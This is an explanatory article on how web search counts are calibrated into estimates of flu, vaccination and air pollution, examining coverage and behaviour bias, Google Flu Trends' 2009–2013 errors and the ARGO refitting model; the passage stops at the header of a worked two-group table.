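# Demographic bias in web search data used for health and environmental monitoring

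## How counts of web searches become measures of illness and pollution

A search signal is a time series or map of how often people make certain web searches. Researchers and companies use it to estimate something else, such as how many people have influenza or how dirty the air is. Researchers have tried such signals on flu, asthma, vaccination, air pollution and wildfire smoke. The appeal is mostly speed. Aiello, Renson and Zivich (2020), in *Social media- and internet-based disease surveillance for public health*, put the usual delay in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) weekly flu reports at one to two weeks. A search company can count queries within minutes. Good air-quality monitors are expensive and many towns lack one, but a search company can count queries there too.

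Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity before the official figure comes out, while forecasting means estimating a future value. Most work with search signals is nowcasting, or forecasting a week or two ahead.

However, people who search the web are not representative of the population. Some groups go online less than others, and groups differ in what they do online when they feel unwell. How much these differences distort an estimate depends on the steps between a person falling ill and the final figure.

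### From a fever to a logged query

A seventy-year-old woman with flu adds to a count of flu searches only if she notices that she is ill, has a device and an internet connection, and decides to look up her symptoms instead of ringing a doctor, asking her daughter or going to bed. She also chooses a search engine and the words to type. The company logs her query with a time and an approximate place, and somebody later counts all the queries that match a chosen list. If she typed "aching all over" and the list contains only "flu symptoms", her search is not counted.

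Search data miss much illness because many people never look up their symptoms. Hochberg, Allon and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Assessment of the Frequency of Online Searches for Symptoms Before Diagnosis*, used a year of Bing logs to identify about 12,000 Americans whose queries stated a diagnosis, such as "I have COPD". Only about 15% had searched for a matching symptom beforehand. The share ranged from 1.8% for cellulitis, a skin infection, to 30.8% for angina or coronary heart disease, and people searched somewhat more when the symptoms were alarming. The figure was higher in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, where 45.7% of 300 emergency patients with new symptoms said they had looked them up before arriving. Part of the gap is probably due to method, because Bing's logs don't include Google searches.

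Many people also look up their symptoms online without seeing a doctor. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, surveyed 654 members of a consumer panel who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. A third said they had looked up their symptoms online without consulting a health provider, 26% had done both, 6% had consulted only a provider and 28% had done neither. Search data can therefore pick up illness that no clinic records. However, everyone on the panel had a computer, so the survey could not count people who are offline.

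Search counts also depend on where people ask their questions. Google was the main search engine for 92.7% of the patients in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, so a count from Bing's logs would miss most of their searches. Some people now ask AI chatbots health questions. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% of Black adults, 16% of White adults and 9% of Hispanic adults in the United States do so.

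This process produces two kinds of error. Differences in internet access and choice of search engine lead to coverage bias, in which some groups make up a smaller share of searchers than of the population. Behaviour bias occurs when groups that are equally ill or exposed differ in how often they search or what words they use. These differences arise as people notice a symptom, decide whether to look it up, and choose their words.

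Differences in who uses a search engine and who searches for their symptoms can compound, as a hypothetical city shows. It has 80,000 residents under 65, of whom 2% have flu, and 20,000 older residents, of whom 5% have it. That makes 1,600 younger and 1,000 older patients, so older people are 38% of the sick. If 90% of younger people and 50% of older people use the search engine, its users include 1,440 younger and 500 older patients, and the older share falls to 26%. If 40% of those younger patients and 20% of the older ones then search for their symptoms, the company logs 576 younger searchers and 100 older ones, and the older share falls to 15%.

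Behaviour bias can also inflate a group's share of the count, because healthy people make flu searches too. Wojcik and colleagues found that flu symptoms in a household raised the rate of flu-related searching by 57%, with a wide confidence interval (5% to 134%). Heavy users of search engines looked up flu more often whether or not anyone was ill. Mothers searched at a consistently high rate, while fathers made roughly nine times as many flu searches when a child had symptoms as when none did (confidence interval 2 to 42). A mother's search is therefore weaker evidence of a sick child than a father's. The survey found no significant differences by race or education, but its sample was too small to detect any but large ones.

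### What researchers receive

Outside the search companies, most researchers work with Google Trends, a free public website. It does not give the number of searches. Google takes a sample of all queries, divides the searches on a topic by all searches in the same place and period, and puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 for the highest point in the selection. The index is thus a share of searching, and a share can rise because the total has shrunk. Suppose a city's residents search as follows:

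| Week | Flu searches | All searches | Share | Index if the user selects weeks 1–2 | Index if the user selects weeks 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.100% | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 0.125% | 100 | 63 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.200% | – | 100 |

The number of flu searches is the same in weeks 1 and 2, but the index rises from 80 to 100 because schools and offices close for a holiday and people make fewer searches for homework and work. Adding week 3 to the selection then changes the values for the two earlier weeks, although the searches made in those weeks are the same.

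Google Trends breaks searches down by time and place but not by age, sex, income or race, so users cannot tell whether a rise in the index came from one group or all of them. Google drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, adds random noise to protect privacy, and shows a term as 0 when few people search for it. Because of this cutoff, searches for symptoms in a small community's own language may always show as 0, however ill its members are. Google cautions that Trends "is not a scientific poll".

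Long series of search data often have to be assembled from shorter ones. For *Detecting Elevated Air Pollution Levels by Monitoring Web Search Queries*, Lin, Yousefi and colleagues (2022) wanted twelve years of daily figures for 152 terms, among them "difficulty breathing" and "haze", in the ten largest US metropolitan areas. They had to download the data in six-month windows, each with its own scale from 0 to 100, and join adjacent windows by matching the month in which they overlapped. Where Google returned no value for a rare term, they filled in random numbers close to zero. Because Google samples its search data, two downloads of the same series can differ, and changes to Google's algorithms can shift the level of a series with no change in what people search for, as *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) explains. In July 2025 Google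 (2025) announced a programming interface that keeps one scale across requests, so the results don't need to be rescaled and joined. It covers only the last five years, gives no absolute counts or demographic detail, and is open to a limited set of testers.

Google has also released a data set of searches for 422 symptoms and conditions by US county, with synonyms and languages merged. Its users sometimes take its size as proof that it is representative. *Inferring Skin-Brain-Skin Connections from Infodemiology Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2024) concludes that bias by age, race or income can be ignored because 95% of Americans use the internet and 87.2% of those use Google. Together, these figures imply that 17% of Americans don't use Google, and this reasoning holds only if those people resemble everyone else. It also doesn't address behaviour bias, which would remain even if every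 American used Google.

Researchers inside a search company can see more detailed data than outsiders can. Chang, Fourney and Horvitz (2023), in *Accurate Measures of Vaccination and Concerns of Vaccine Holdouts*, used individual, anonymised Bing logs with locations given by ZIP code (US postal district). They could follow a user from a vague query such as "covid vaccine" to a click on a pharmacy's booking page, which let them identify 7.45 million people seeking the vaccine. Location data also lets such researchers estimate how much of the population their logs cover. *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which also used Bing logs, calculated the share of each ZIP code's residents who used Bing. Researchers usually estimate income or race by matching ZIP codes to census tables, which describe the neighbourhood and may not fit the person who searched.

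The same Bing study compared nine search terms on Bing and Google and found that searches for them rose and fell at nearly the same times on both. This suggests that the choice between the two search engines makes little difference, but the comparison does not cover people who use neither.

### Fitting searches to an official series

A search signal has no units that a health department could use. To turn an index of 63 into a rate of illness, researchers need official or clinical figures, called reference data, to fit a search-based model and judge its results. Vaccination studies use official vaccination rates, and pollution studies use readings from monitors.

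Most flu models estimate influenza-like illness (ILI), which CDC defines as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. Until the 2021–22 season, the definition also required that the patient have no known cause other than influenza. ILI now explicitly includes COVID-19 and other infections with the same symptoms, so models fitted to older figures estimated something slightly different. The figures come from ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient providers across the United States who report each week how many of their patients' visits were for ILI. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* gives a total of more than 124 million patient visits for the 2024–25 season. The main measure is the percentage of visits that are for ILI. The national baseline for 2025–26, the upper limit of normal for weeks with little flu, is 3.1%. Cobern, Kekatos and Benadjaoud (2026) reported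 that the percentage reached about 8% around the New Year of 2026, the highest since records began in 1997.

ILINet has gaps too. It does not count people who stay at home with flu, and CDC warns that it may over-represent some populations within a state. Aiello and colleagues conclude that a model fitted to such figures will reproduce their biases. ILINet and search data also cover age groups differently. In early October 2025, influenza-like illness made up 5.3% of visits for children under five and 0.6% for people aged 65 and over, according to CDC's *U.S. Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)*. Toddlers do not search the web, so the search signal for the age group with the highest rate depends entirely on what parents type.

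The simplest model is a straight line:

ILI in week t = a + b × (search index in week t) + error

Calibration means choosing the coefficients, here a and b, so that the estimates match the reference data for past weeks. If ILI was 2% when the index was 20 and 4% when it was 60, then b is 0.05 and a is 1. An index of 80 this week then gives an estimate of 5%, days before CDC publishes its figure. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a regression of this kind based on 45 queries. Later models usually add the official figures for previous weeks, since last week's flu level helps predict this week's.

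Calibration is common but not universal. England's COVID-19 surveillance included a search signal that its makers never fitted to case counts. According to *The impact of social and physical distancing measures on COVID-19 activity*, they weighted searches for each symptom by how often early British patients had reported it, then adjusted the result for searches prompted by news coverage.

One of the two common measures of success in this literature is correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two series rise and fall together. Chang and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.86 between their estimates and official vaccination rates across US states, and 0.79 without their correction for Bing's uneven coverage. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are close to the official values. If official rates of influenza-like illness are 2%, 3%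 and 4% and a model gives 4%, 6% and 8%, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is twice the official rate.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) reveals that mistake. It is the square root of the average of the squared weekly errors. It gives a typical error in the units of the quantity itself, and large misses count for more. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 points average 1.5, but their RMSE is 1.7. In the example of the doubled estimates, the RMSE is 3.1 points.

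A low RMSE does not prove that the searches helped, because the model's accuracy may come from the official figures from earlier weeks. A fair test compares the same model with and without the search data. When Wojcik and colleagues did this for forecasts of national ILI one week ahead, past figures alone gave an RMSE of 0.279 percentage points, and adding flu searches lowered it to 0.270. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, made similar comparisons for forecasts one to fourteen days ahead. Searches for "loss of smell" cut the error in forecasts of COVID-19 cases by about 10%, while searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests less accurate. Velichko and Mahmoud point out that a query may come from someone who is ill, is worried or has just seen the news.

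Researchers usually compute both measures for a whole country or state, where errors for different groups can cancel out. If a model overestimates ILI by one point for the four-fifths of the population under 65 and underestimates it by four points for people 65 and over, the national estimate will be exactly right.

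## Google Flu Trends and the competing explanations of its errors

All sides in the debate over search data cite Google Flu Trends because its estimates were at times badly wrong for the United States as a whole, not only for groups within it. Google launched the service in November 2008, extended it to more than two dozen countries and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. During that time, it missed the start of a pandemic and estimated an ordinary flu season at twice its actual size. The researchers who examined these errors mostly attributed them to causes other than unrepresentative searchers, although critics often treat the errors as proof that unrepresentative searchers produce wrong estimates.

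### How Google built the estimate

The method comes from *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues at Google and the CDC. They started with the 50 million most common queries in the United States from 2003 to 2008, rather than a list of flu words. They counted each query by week and state, then divided the count by all searches in that week and state. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate queries.

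The researchers fitted their model to CDC's weekly percentages of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in nine regions. The weeks from September 2003 to March 2007 gave them 128 data points per region, or 1,152 in all. CDC supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the researchers left those weeks out of the fitting, but they still used the finished model to estimate illness rates for them.

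The model was close to the straight line described earlier, but on a different scale:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + error

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, Q is the share of searches that are flu-related, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). When both shares are small, the equation means that a 10% rise in the share of flu-related searches goes with a fixed percentage rise in the share of ILI visits, whatever the region, year or season.

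To choose the queries, Ginsberg and colleagues tested each of the 50 million separately as Q. In each region, they fitted the model to 96 of the 128 weeks and compared its estimates with the data for the other 32. They did this four times, holding back different weeks each time, which gave 36 correlations per query across the nine regions. They then ranked the queries by their average correlation. In all, they fitted 450 million models.

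The researchers then added up the best queries and found that using 45 gave the closest fit to weeks held back from the fitting. Performance dropped steeply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", and searches about high school basketball were also in the top 100. The researchers judged that all 45 chosen queries were connected with flu, but for many the connection was loose. The biggest topic was complications of flu, and the list also included antibiotics and related diseases.

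The final model covered the whole country and used the sum of the 45 queries as Q. On 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures across the regions, and the lowest was 0.92. The estimates were ready one to two weeks before CDC's. The method never used the age, sex, income or race of the people searching, and Ginsberg and colleagues noted that search queries cannot supply such data. They also warned that in a pandemic, panic among healthy people might push the estimates too high.

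### The record from 2009 to 2015

The first pandemic came within months, and the estimates were far too low. A new H1N1 influenza virus, "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, later compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with clinical figures. Besides the weekly peak, they measured the excess, meaning the ILI above the level normal for the time of year, added up over an epidemic. These are their national results for the three epidemics that matter most here:

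| Epidemic | Version of the model | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess as a share of the official excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 | Revised | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

Google introduced the revised model on 24 September 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, describes the change. Google reselected the queries using data that included the first months of the pandemic, replacing the original 40 or so with about 160. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

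Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions had performed well before and during the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that captured 3% of the spring wave. They relied on correlation, which was 0.91 for the original model over the whole pandemic, but that model's RMSE had tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates and the official figures also correlated closely in the spring of 2009, even though one series hardly rose. Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.29 for roughly the same months, probably because they had dropped the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage.

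The revised model did well for about two years and then began to overestimate flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimate was above CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. At the start of 2012 it was about 65% too high. Few people noticed, because flu was mild that winter and the absolute error was small.

The errors drew wide attention the next winter. In the week of 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% and CDC's figure was 4.52%. Copeland, Romano and colleagues gave those numbers in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the episode, and added that the largest national error since the launch had until then been 1.13 points. That maximum can't include the estimates Google originally published in 2009, when the original model was too low by an average of 1.4 points. Google had replaced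 those estimates with values recalculated from the revised model, which Copeland and colleagues presumably used.

*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google's estimates also peaked three weeks late in 2012–13.

Google changed the model again for the 2013–14 season. Lazer and colleagues found that the errors shrank, but the estimated peak was still about 30% too high and the estimates exceeded CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks. Google revised the model once more in October 2014, then closed the public service the following summer and offered its data to selected research teams.

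Google Flu Trends made two kinds of error. Its estimate barely moved in the spring of 2009, and its estimates were nearly always too high from August 2011. The same explanation may well not account for both.

### Too many queries and too few winters

With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries will fit by accident. The data points are also not independent, because flu in one week resembles flu in the week before, and the nine regions have their flu seasons at about the same time. In effect, the researchers had only four winters to learn from. They required queries to fit in all nine regions, which protected against local coincidences but not against things that happen across the country every winter, such as the basketball season.

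In *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2018) use "deceptiveness" to mean the share of an estimate that rests on coincidence. A model that relies on queries that merely coincide with flu season can perform well for years, but it will fail when flu comes at an unusual time of year.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the 2009 flu pandemic. Google's staff had kept searches about basketball, a winter sport, out of the model, but they had left in searches about bronchitis, strep throat and antibiotics, which are also more common in winter, whether or not flu is circulating. Cook and colleagues tested some queries separately. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures through the pandemic, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", which had tracked them in earlier years, fell well short.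 A model dominated by complications and related illnesses was bound to underestimate an epidemic that arrived in April, especially since it had been fitted only to weeks in the flu season.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) provide further support in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. They used Google Correlate, a public tool that listed the queries whose history best matched any series a user entered. When they entered CDC's figures up to March 2009, the matches included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". After they extended the series to May 2010, which added the pandemic, most matches were about flu.

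Chance matches explain much less of the later errors. By then Google had reselected the queries using out-of-season data, and the 2012–13 epidemic came in winter, when a query that only follows the calendar should work fairly well. Chance matches should also produce errors in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain why the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

### News coverage and changes to Google's search page

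Copeland and colleagues at Google attributed the 2012–13 error to heavy news coverage of a severe season, which they argued led worried people to search for flu when they were not ill. They had designed their existing filter for such surges to handle spikes lasting three to seven days, but this time searches stayed high for the whole season.

The weekly figures fit this account well. Between the week of 23 December and the week of 13 January, CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu fell from 6.1% to 4.5%, while Google's search-based estimate rose from 7.9% to 10.6%. New York State declared a public health emergency on 12 January, when the share of visits for flu had been below its peak for weeks.

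Lazer and colleagues were not persuaded, because the estimates had already been 65% too high a year earlier, in a season without unusual coverage. They also noted that Google's chart of news volume seemed to begin only in 2010, so it left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu coverage of 2009, when the revised model's figures had stayed accurate.

The point about the mild winter of 2011–12 is strong, but the point about earlier scares is weaker. In 2009 people searched for "swine flu", and Cook and colleagues explained that the model left out such queries because they had not matched official data in previous seasons. Searches for swine flu prompted by fear therefore could not change the estimate.

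Queries containing the word "flu" made up 2% of the original model's search volume and 38% of the search volume in the revised version in use by 2013. The change was sensible because general flu queries had remained useful in 2009 while pneumonia queries had not. But it probably made the model more sensitive to heavy winter news coverage of ordinary flu.

Changes to Google's search page are a more plausible explanation for the error that began in 2011. In June of that year Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes would increase flu searches even if flu cases did not increase. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell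 closely with the model's errors. The long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement.

Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to the search page were at least part of the cause. These changes cannot explain the underestimate in 2009, and they don't fully explain the error in January 2013 either. A lasting change to the page should inflate the estimates by a fairly steady proportion, yet the error went from 65% to more than 130% in a year. Plausibly, the search page raised the estimates from 2011, and the news added a surge in 2012–13. Nobody outside Google could check this, because the company never published the list of queries. Google had a reason to withhold it, since searches for one of the queries rose at once when a newspaper printed it in 2008.

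*Social media*, a later review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates partly to news coverage and partly to the model's inability to distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms.

### Could a change in who was ill explain the errors?

A constant difference between searchers and the population cannot produce errors like these. If old people with flu always make fewer searches than young people with flu, and always make up the same proportion of patients, fitting the coefficients corrects for the difference and the national estimate is right. Priedhorsky and colleagues call this static sample bias and distinguish it from drift, in which the relation between searching and illness changes over time. Demographic bias can cause an error in one particular year only if groups differ in how many of the model's queries they make per doctor visit and the mix of patients changes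 after the fitting.

Flu patients were unusually young in 2009. Olson and colleagues list the age distribution of the epidemics among the possible reasons both versions of the model performed poorly, along with changes in search behaviour, the season and geography. They did not test any of these explanations. Google Flu Trends did not provide patients' ages, and they noted that an adult may be searching on behalf of a sick child in another state.

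The most familiar kind of demographic bias would have caused errors in the opposite direction from those that occurred. If older people search less than younger people when they have flu, as in the hypothetical city described earlier, the young patients of 2009 would have made more searches than usual for each doctor visit. The estimate would then have been too high, but it was far too low. The main virus of 2012–13, H3N2, was particularly hard on old people. If it also raised the average age of patients, the estimate should have been too low, but it was more than double the official figure.

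A demographic explanation of the 2009 error therefore requires that parents make fewer of the listed searches for a sick child than adults make for themselves. Suppose that parents make 2 listed searches for every 10 child visits, and adults make 6 for every 10 of their own. If half the patients in a normal winter are children, the average is 4 searches per 10 visits. If 80% of the patients in a pandemic are children, the average falls to 2.8, and an estimate proportional to searches would be 30% too low. If every patient were a child, it would be 50% too low.

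The actual shortfall was 97%. Even if every patient were a child, this mechanism alone could explain that shortfall only if adults searched more than 60 times as often for themselves as for their children. The limited evidence on parents, from the survey by Wojcik and colleagues described earlier, suggests the opposite.

Age might still have affected the estimates by influencing which terms people searched for. If young patients developed pneumonia less often, or their parents worried about it less, searches about complications would have lagged behind flu visits, and Cook and colleagues did find this lag. But those searches made up 48% of the original model's volume, so even if they had not risen at all, the estimate would have lost roughly half of the excess, and something else would have to account for the rest.

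Cook and colleagues found that queries in nearly every category were too few, and suggested causes unrelated to age. People may use different words for flu in summer. People with mild symptoms may also have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure but not the number of searches.

A change in the mix of patients could explain the overestimates of 2011 to 2013 only if patients had shifted towards people who search a great deal per doctor visit, and if that shift had lasted two years, through summers and winters and through a mild season and a severe one. Even if every flu patient in 2012–13 had belonged to a single group, that group would have needed to search about 2.7 times as much per visit as the average patient in the years used to fit the model. Growth in the number of Google users would not by itself have caused the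 overestimates, because the model used flu searches as a share of all searches. New users would have raised that share only if flu made up more of their searches than it did of existing users' searches.

No published analysis of the errors shows that demographic bias caused any of them. Olson and colleagues suggest patients' age as a possible explanation for both the 2009 and 2012–13 failures. Cook and colleagues, writing about 2009, do not mention it. Copeland and colleagues attribute the 2012–13 failure to news coverage, while Lazer and colleagues attribute it to changes at Google and the decision to ignore recent official figures. Wojcik and colleagues, who include several of the same critics, say that the tendency to search probably differs between demographic groups and probably correlates with how much flu each group has. They present this as a general problem in measuring flu from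 searches and do not claim that it caused Google's errors.

These explanations all concern national errors, apart from some regional and city comparisons. They do not show whether the estimates were less accurate for poor people than for rich people, which would require figures for each group.

### What weekly refitting repaired

Lazer and colleagues had noticed that if Google's estimate was too high one week, it would probably be too high the next, so anyone who compared it with CDC's latest report could have corrected much of the error. In 2013–14, Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.211 percentage points. Their model, which combined Google's estimates with recent CDC figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors, reduced this to 0.085. The improvement was not statistically significant in the national data, which covered only about thirty weeks, but it was significant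 across ten regions.

Yang and colleagues built a full model on the same principle and called it ARGO, for "autoregression with Google search data". Autoregression means predicting a series from its own past values. Their equation was:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + error

Here y(t) is the ILI percentage in week t on the logit scale. The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks of official figures, and the second covers 100 search queries, each with its own coefficient. Google Flu Trends added its queries together and gave the total a single coefficient, so a surge in one query could raise the estimate.

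Yang and colleagues refit ARGO every week, when a new CDC figure arrives, using only the latest 104 weeks of data. The model has more than 150 coefficients, too many for 104 weeks of data to determine, so they add a penalty on coefficient size that sets most of them to exactly zero. On average, 14 of the 100 queries have nonzero coefficients in any week. If searches for a query rise sharply and doctor visits do not, that query loses weight at the next refit.

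They tested ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it official figures only up to the week before each estimate. The RMSEs below are converted into percentage points. The column for last week's figure gives the error from using that figure as the current week's estimate.

| Period | Last week's official figure | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
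| 2009 pandemic | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 2011–12 season | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.50 | 2.22 | 0.34 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Over the whole period, Google Flu Trends was less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's number. Its respectable result for 2009 overstates its accuracy, because Google fitted the revised model to part of that year's pandemic after the fact. In 2012–13, ARGO's error was less than a sixth of Google's, even though ARGO drew its queries from a list that Yang and colleagues had not changed since 2010.

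ARGO made errors at the same difficult times. It underestimated the sudden start of the pandemic in the week ending 2 May 2009 because it relied on past official data, which brought its estimate closer to the normal level for spring. A week later, the refitted model gave more weight to searches and less to the past data. In 2012–13, the surge in searches caused ARGO to miss the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by three or four.

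Google's own experiments also reduced the error without using any information about who was searching. For the worst week of January 2013, Copeland and colleagues reported that refitting the existing model to data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. A different kind of regression, with a separate coefficient for each query, gave 5.82%. CDC's figure was 4.52%, so the regression removed nearly four-fifths of the error.

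ARGO's success counts against the idea that the national failures were mainly demographic, and it gives some support to the view that fitting to official figures makes a representative sample unnecessary. It isn't conclusive, because refitting corrects for a shift whatever its cause. If the patients in some winter are younger than usual and their parents search less, the coefficients will adjust within a few weeks, just as they do after a burst of news or a change to the search page. The result shows that the relation between searches and doctor visits had shifted and that recent official data could track the shift, but it doesn't show why the relation shifted.

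The repair also depends on regular official figures. Yang and colleagues wrote that their method would work with any suitable reference series, and the CDC provides weekly figures for the United States as a whole. But the model can't be refitted for a particular group unless someone regularly reports flu levels in that group.

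## The view that fitting to official figures makes a representative sample unnecessary

ARGO gave accurate national estimates without any information about who was searching, and there is a general argument for why this can work. A pollster needs a representative sample because the answers themselves are the estimate. A researcher who fits searches to CDC's figures treats them more like the mercury in a thermometer, whose height means nothing until someone marks the glass against known temperatures. On this view, the scarcity of older people among searchers does no harm as long as searches rise and fall with illness in the whole population.

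Some official statisticians reason in the same way. *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (Markwitz, Moretti and Salvatore, 2026) distinguishes two uses of the data people leave behind online. Researchers who measure something directly from such data, such as well-being from Twitter posts, have to deal with the people the data leave out, while those who only want help predicting a survey result can use the data as a proxy.

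Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2019), in *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*, write that this second use allows statisticians to "circumvent" the problem of selection. They added Google searches for terms such as "werkloos" (unemployed) to the model used to produce the Netherlands' monthly unemployment figures. The model is based on a survey of randomly chosen addresses, whose results arrive a month late, while the search data are available immediately. Adding the searches improved the model's fit, but the size of the improvement depended on choices such as whether to use weekly or monthly search data.

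*Social media as a data source for official statistics* describes a similar exercise with the Dutch Consumer Confidence Index, a monthly survey of about 1,000 people. Adding an index of mood in social media posts cut the standard error of early estimates by about 17%, without any adjustment to make the people posting representative of the Dutch population.

### The argument applied to disease

Priedhorsky and colleagues describe disease surveillance as communication over a noisy channel. The true rate of illness is the message, and health officials receive a garbled version of it. For search data, the count x of a given query in a given week is:

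x = u + δ + ε

Here u is the number of searches prompted by illness, δ is systematic noise and ε is random noise. Static sample bias adds the same amount to δ every week, so the model's intercept can absorb it. If healthy people always make 500 flu searches a week, fitting the model effectively subtracts 500.

Priedhorsky and colleagues argue that good practice is enough to deal with static bias. But they consider drift, meaning changes in δ such as a surge of searches prompted by news coverage, perhaps the most pernicious problem for internet surveillance.

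They also argue that fitting corrects for the users' demographics. If men are over-represented among users and some queries come mainly from men, the regression will give those queries smaller coefficients. The estimates should then be "roughly as biased as the reference data".

This second argument is weaker than the one about the intercept. It requires the two groups to use different queries, but men and women with a fever may well type the same words. It also requires past weeks in which illness rates among men and women diverged. If the two rates always moved together, so did the two sets of queries, and many pairs of coefficients would have fitted equally well. Priedhorsky and colleagues argue for the claim but do not test it on data.

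They did go on to test their idea of deceptiveness. For a single query in a single week, they define it as:

deceptiveness = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|)

If illness prompts 600 of 1,000 flu searches, news coverage 300 and chance 100, the deceptiveness, or the share not prompted by illness, is 0.4. We can't observe it directly because nobody knows which searches came from illness, but sometimes it is clearly close to 1. For example, readers requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times in 2013, when the United States had two cases.

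Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, tested whether knowing a query's deceptiveness improves flu estimates. They fitted models to one, two or three US flu seasons and then estimated the next two without refitting. Searches such as "how long are you contagious" fitted the first three seasons well but led to severe overestimates of the peaks in the fourth and fifth.

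The researchers made 500 artificial search series by mixing the official flu curve with random noise and with distortions such as bursts of media interest, slow drift and yearly cycles. They therefore knew how deceptive each series was. For real Google searches they had to guess. They took the Wikipedia article on influenza and the 572 articles it links to, turned the titles into search terms, and used each article's distance from "Influenza" in Wikipedia's category tree as a stand-in for deceptiveness. The regression then chose coefficients β to minimise:

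sum of squared errors + λ Σ κᵢβᵢ²

The penalty κ is larger for more deceptive queries, so "george w bush" needs stronger evidence than "influenza" to get the same coefficient. Bush's name is on the list because he was president shortly before the 2009 pandemic.

With good information on deceptiveness, the median RMSE in the final season was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for a regression that penalised all queries equally. Most of the gain came from the artificial series. Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues found a median improvement across their accuracy measures of 2.1 times for those series and 1.06 times for Google's search topics. The experiment supports at least a modest remedy for coincidental matches. It provides no evidence about demographic bias, because none of the distortions represented a change in who was ill or who was searching, and the researchers measured accuracy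 only for the whole country.

### Two groups and one straight line

A little algebra shows when the argument holds. For each group in the population, let:

- w be its share of all searches
- a be the share of its own searches that would concern flu even if none of its members were ill
- b be the rise in that share for each percentage point of illness
- p be its illness rate
- n be its share of the population

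Then, adding up over the groups:

signal = Σ w(a + bp)

truth = Σ np

Suppose that one epidemic drives every group's illness, so that p = cm. Here m is the size of the epidemic this week and c is a fixed number for each group, perhaps 2 for children and 0.5 for older people. The two equations become:

signal = Σ wa + m Σ wbc

truth = m Σ nc

Everything except m is constant, so the truth is a straight-line function of the signal:

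truth = (signal − Σ wa) × (Σ nc / Σ wbc)

Calibration fits this line to data from past weeks, so nobody has to know w, a, b or c for any group. This works however unevenly the groups search. If older people never go online, their w is zero, but the estimate still includes the right amount of flu among them because their flu rises whenever everyone else's does. This is the strongest argument for calibration, and it is mathematically correct.

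Now suppose that the groups' rates change by different amounts. Write β for the slope of the fitted line, Σ nc / Σ wbc. The resulting error is:

change in estimate − change in truth = Σ (βwb − n) × (change in p)

The estimate gives each group's illness a weight of βwb, but the correct weight is n. Calibration makes the errors in these weights cancel out for the mix of illness across groups in past epidemics, but the weights for individual groups can still be wrong.

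Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, but A makes 80% of the searches. In each group, 0.1% of searches concern flu when nobody is ill, and each percentage point of illness raises that share by 0.05 percentage points. In past seasons both groups had the same illness rates, so a researcher has correctly fitted the line relating flu searches to illness.

| Ill in A | Ill in B | True rate | Flu share of searches | Estimate |
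|---|---|---|---|---|
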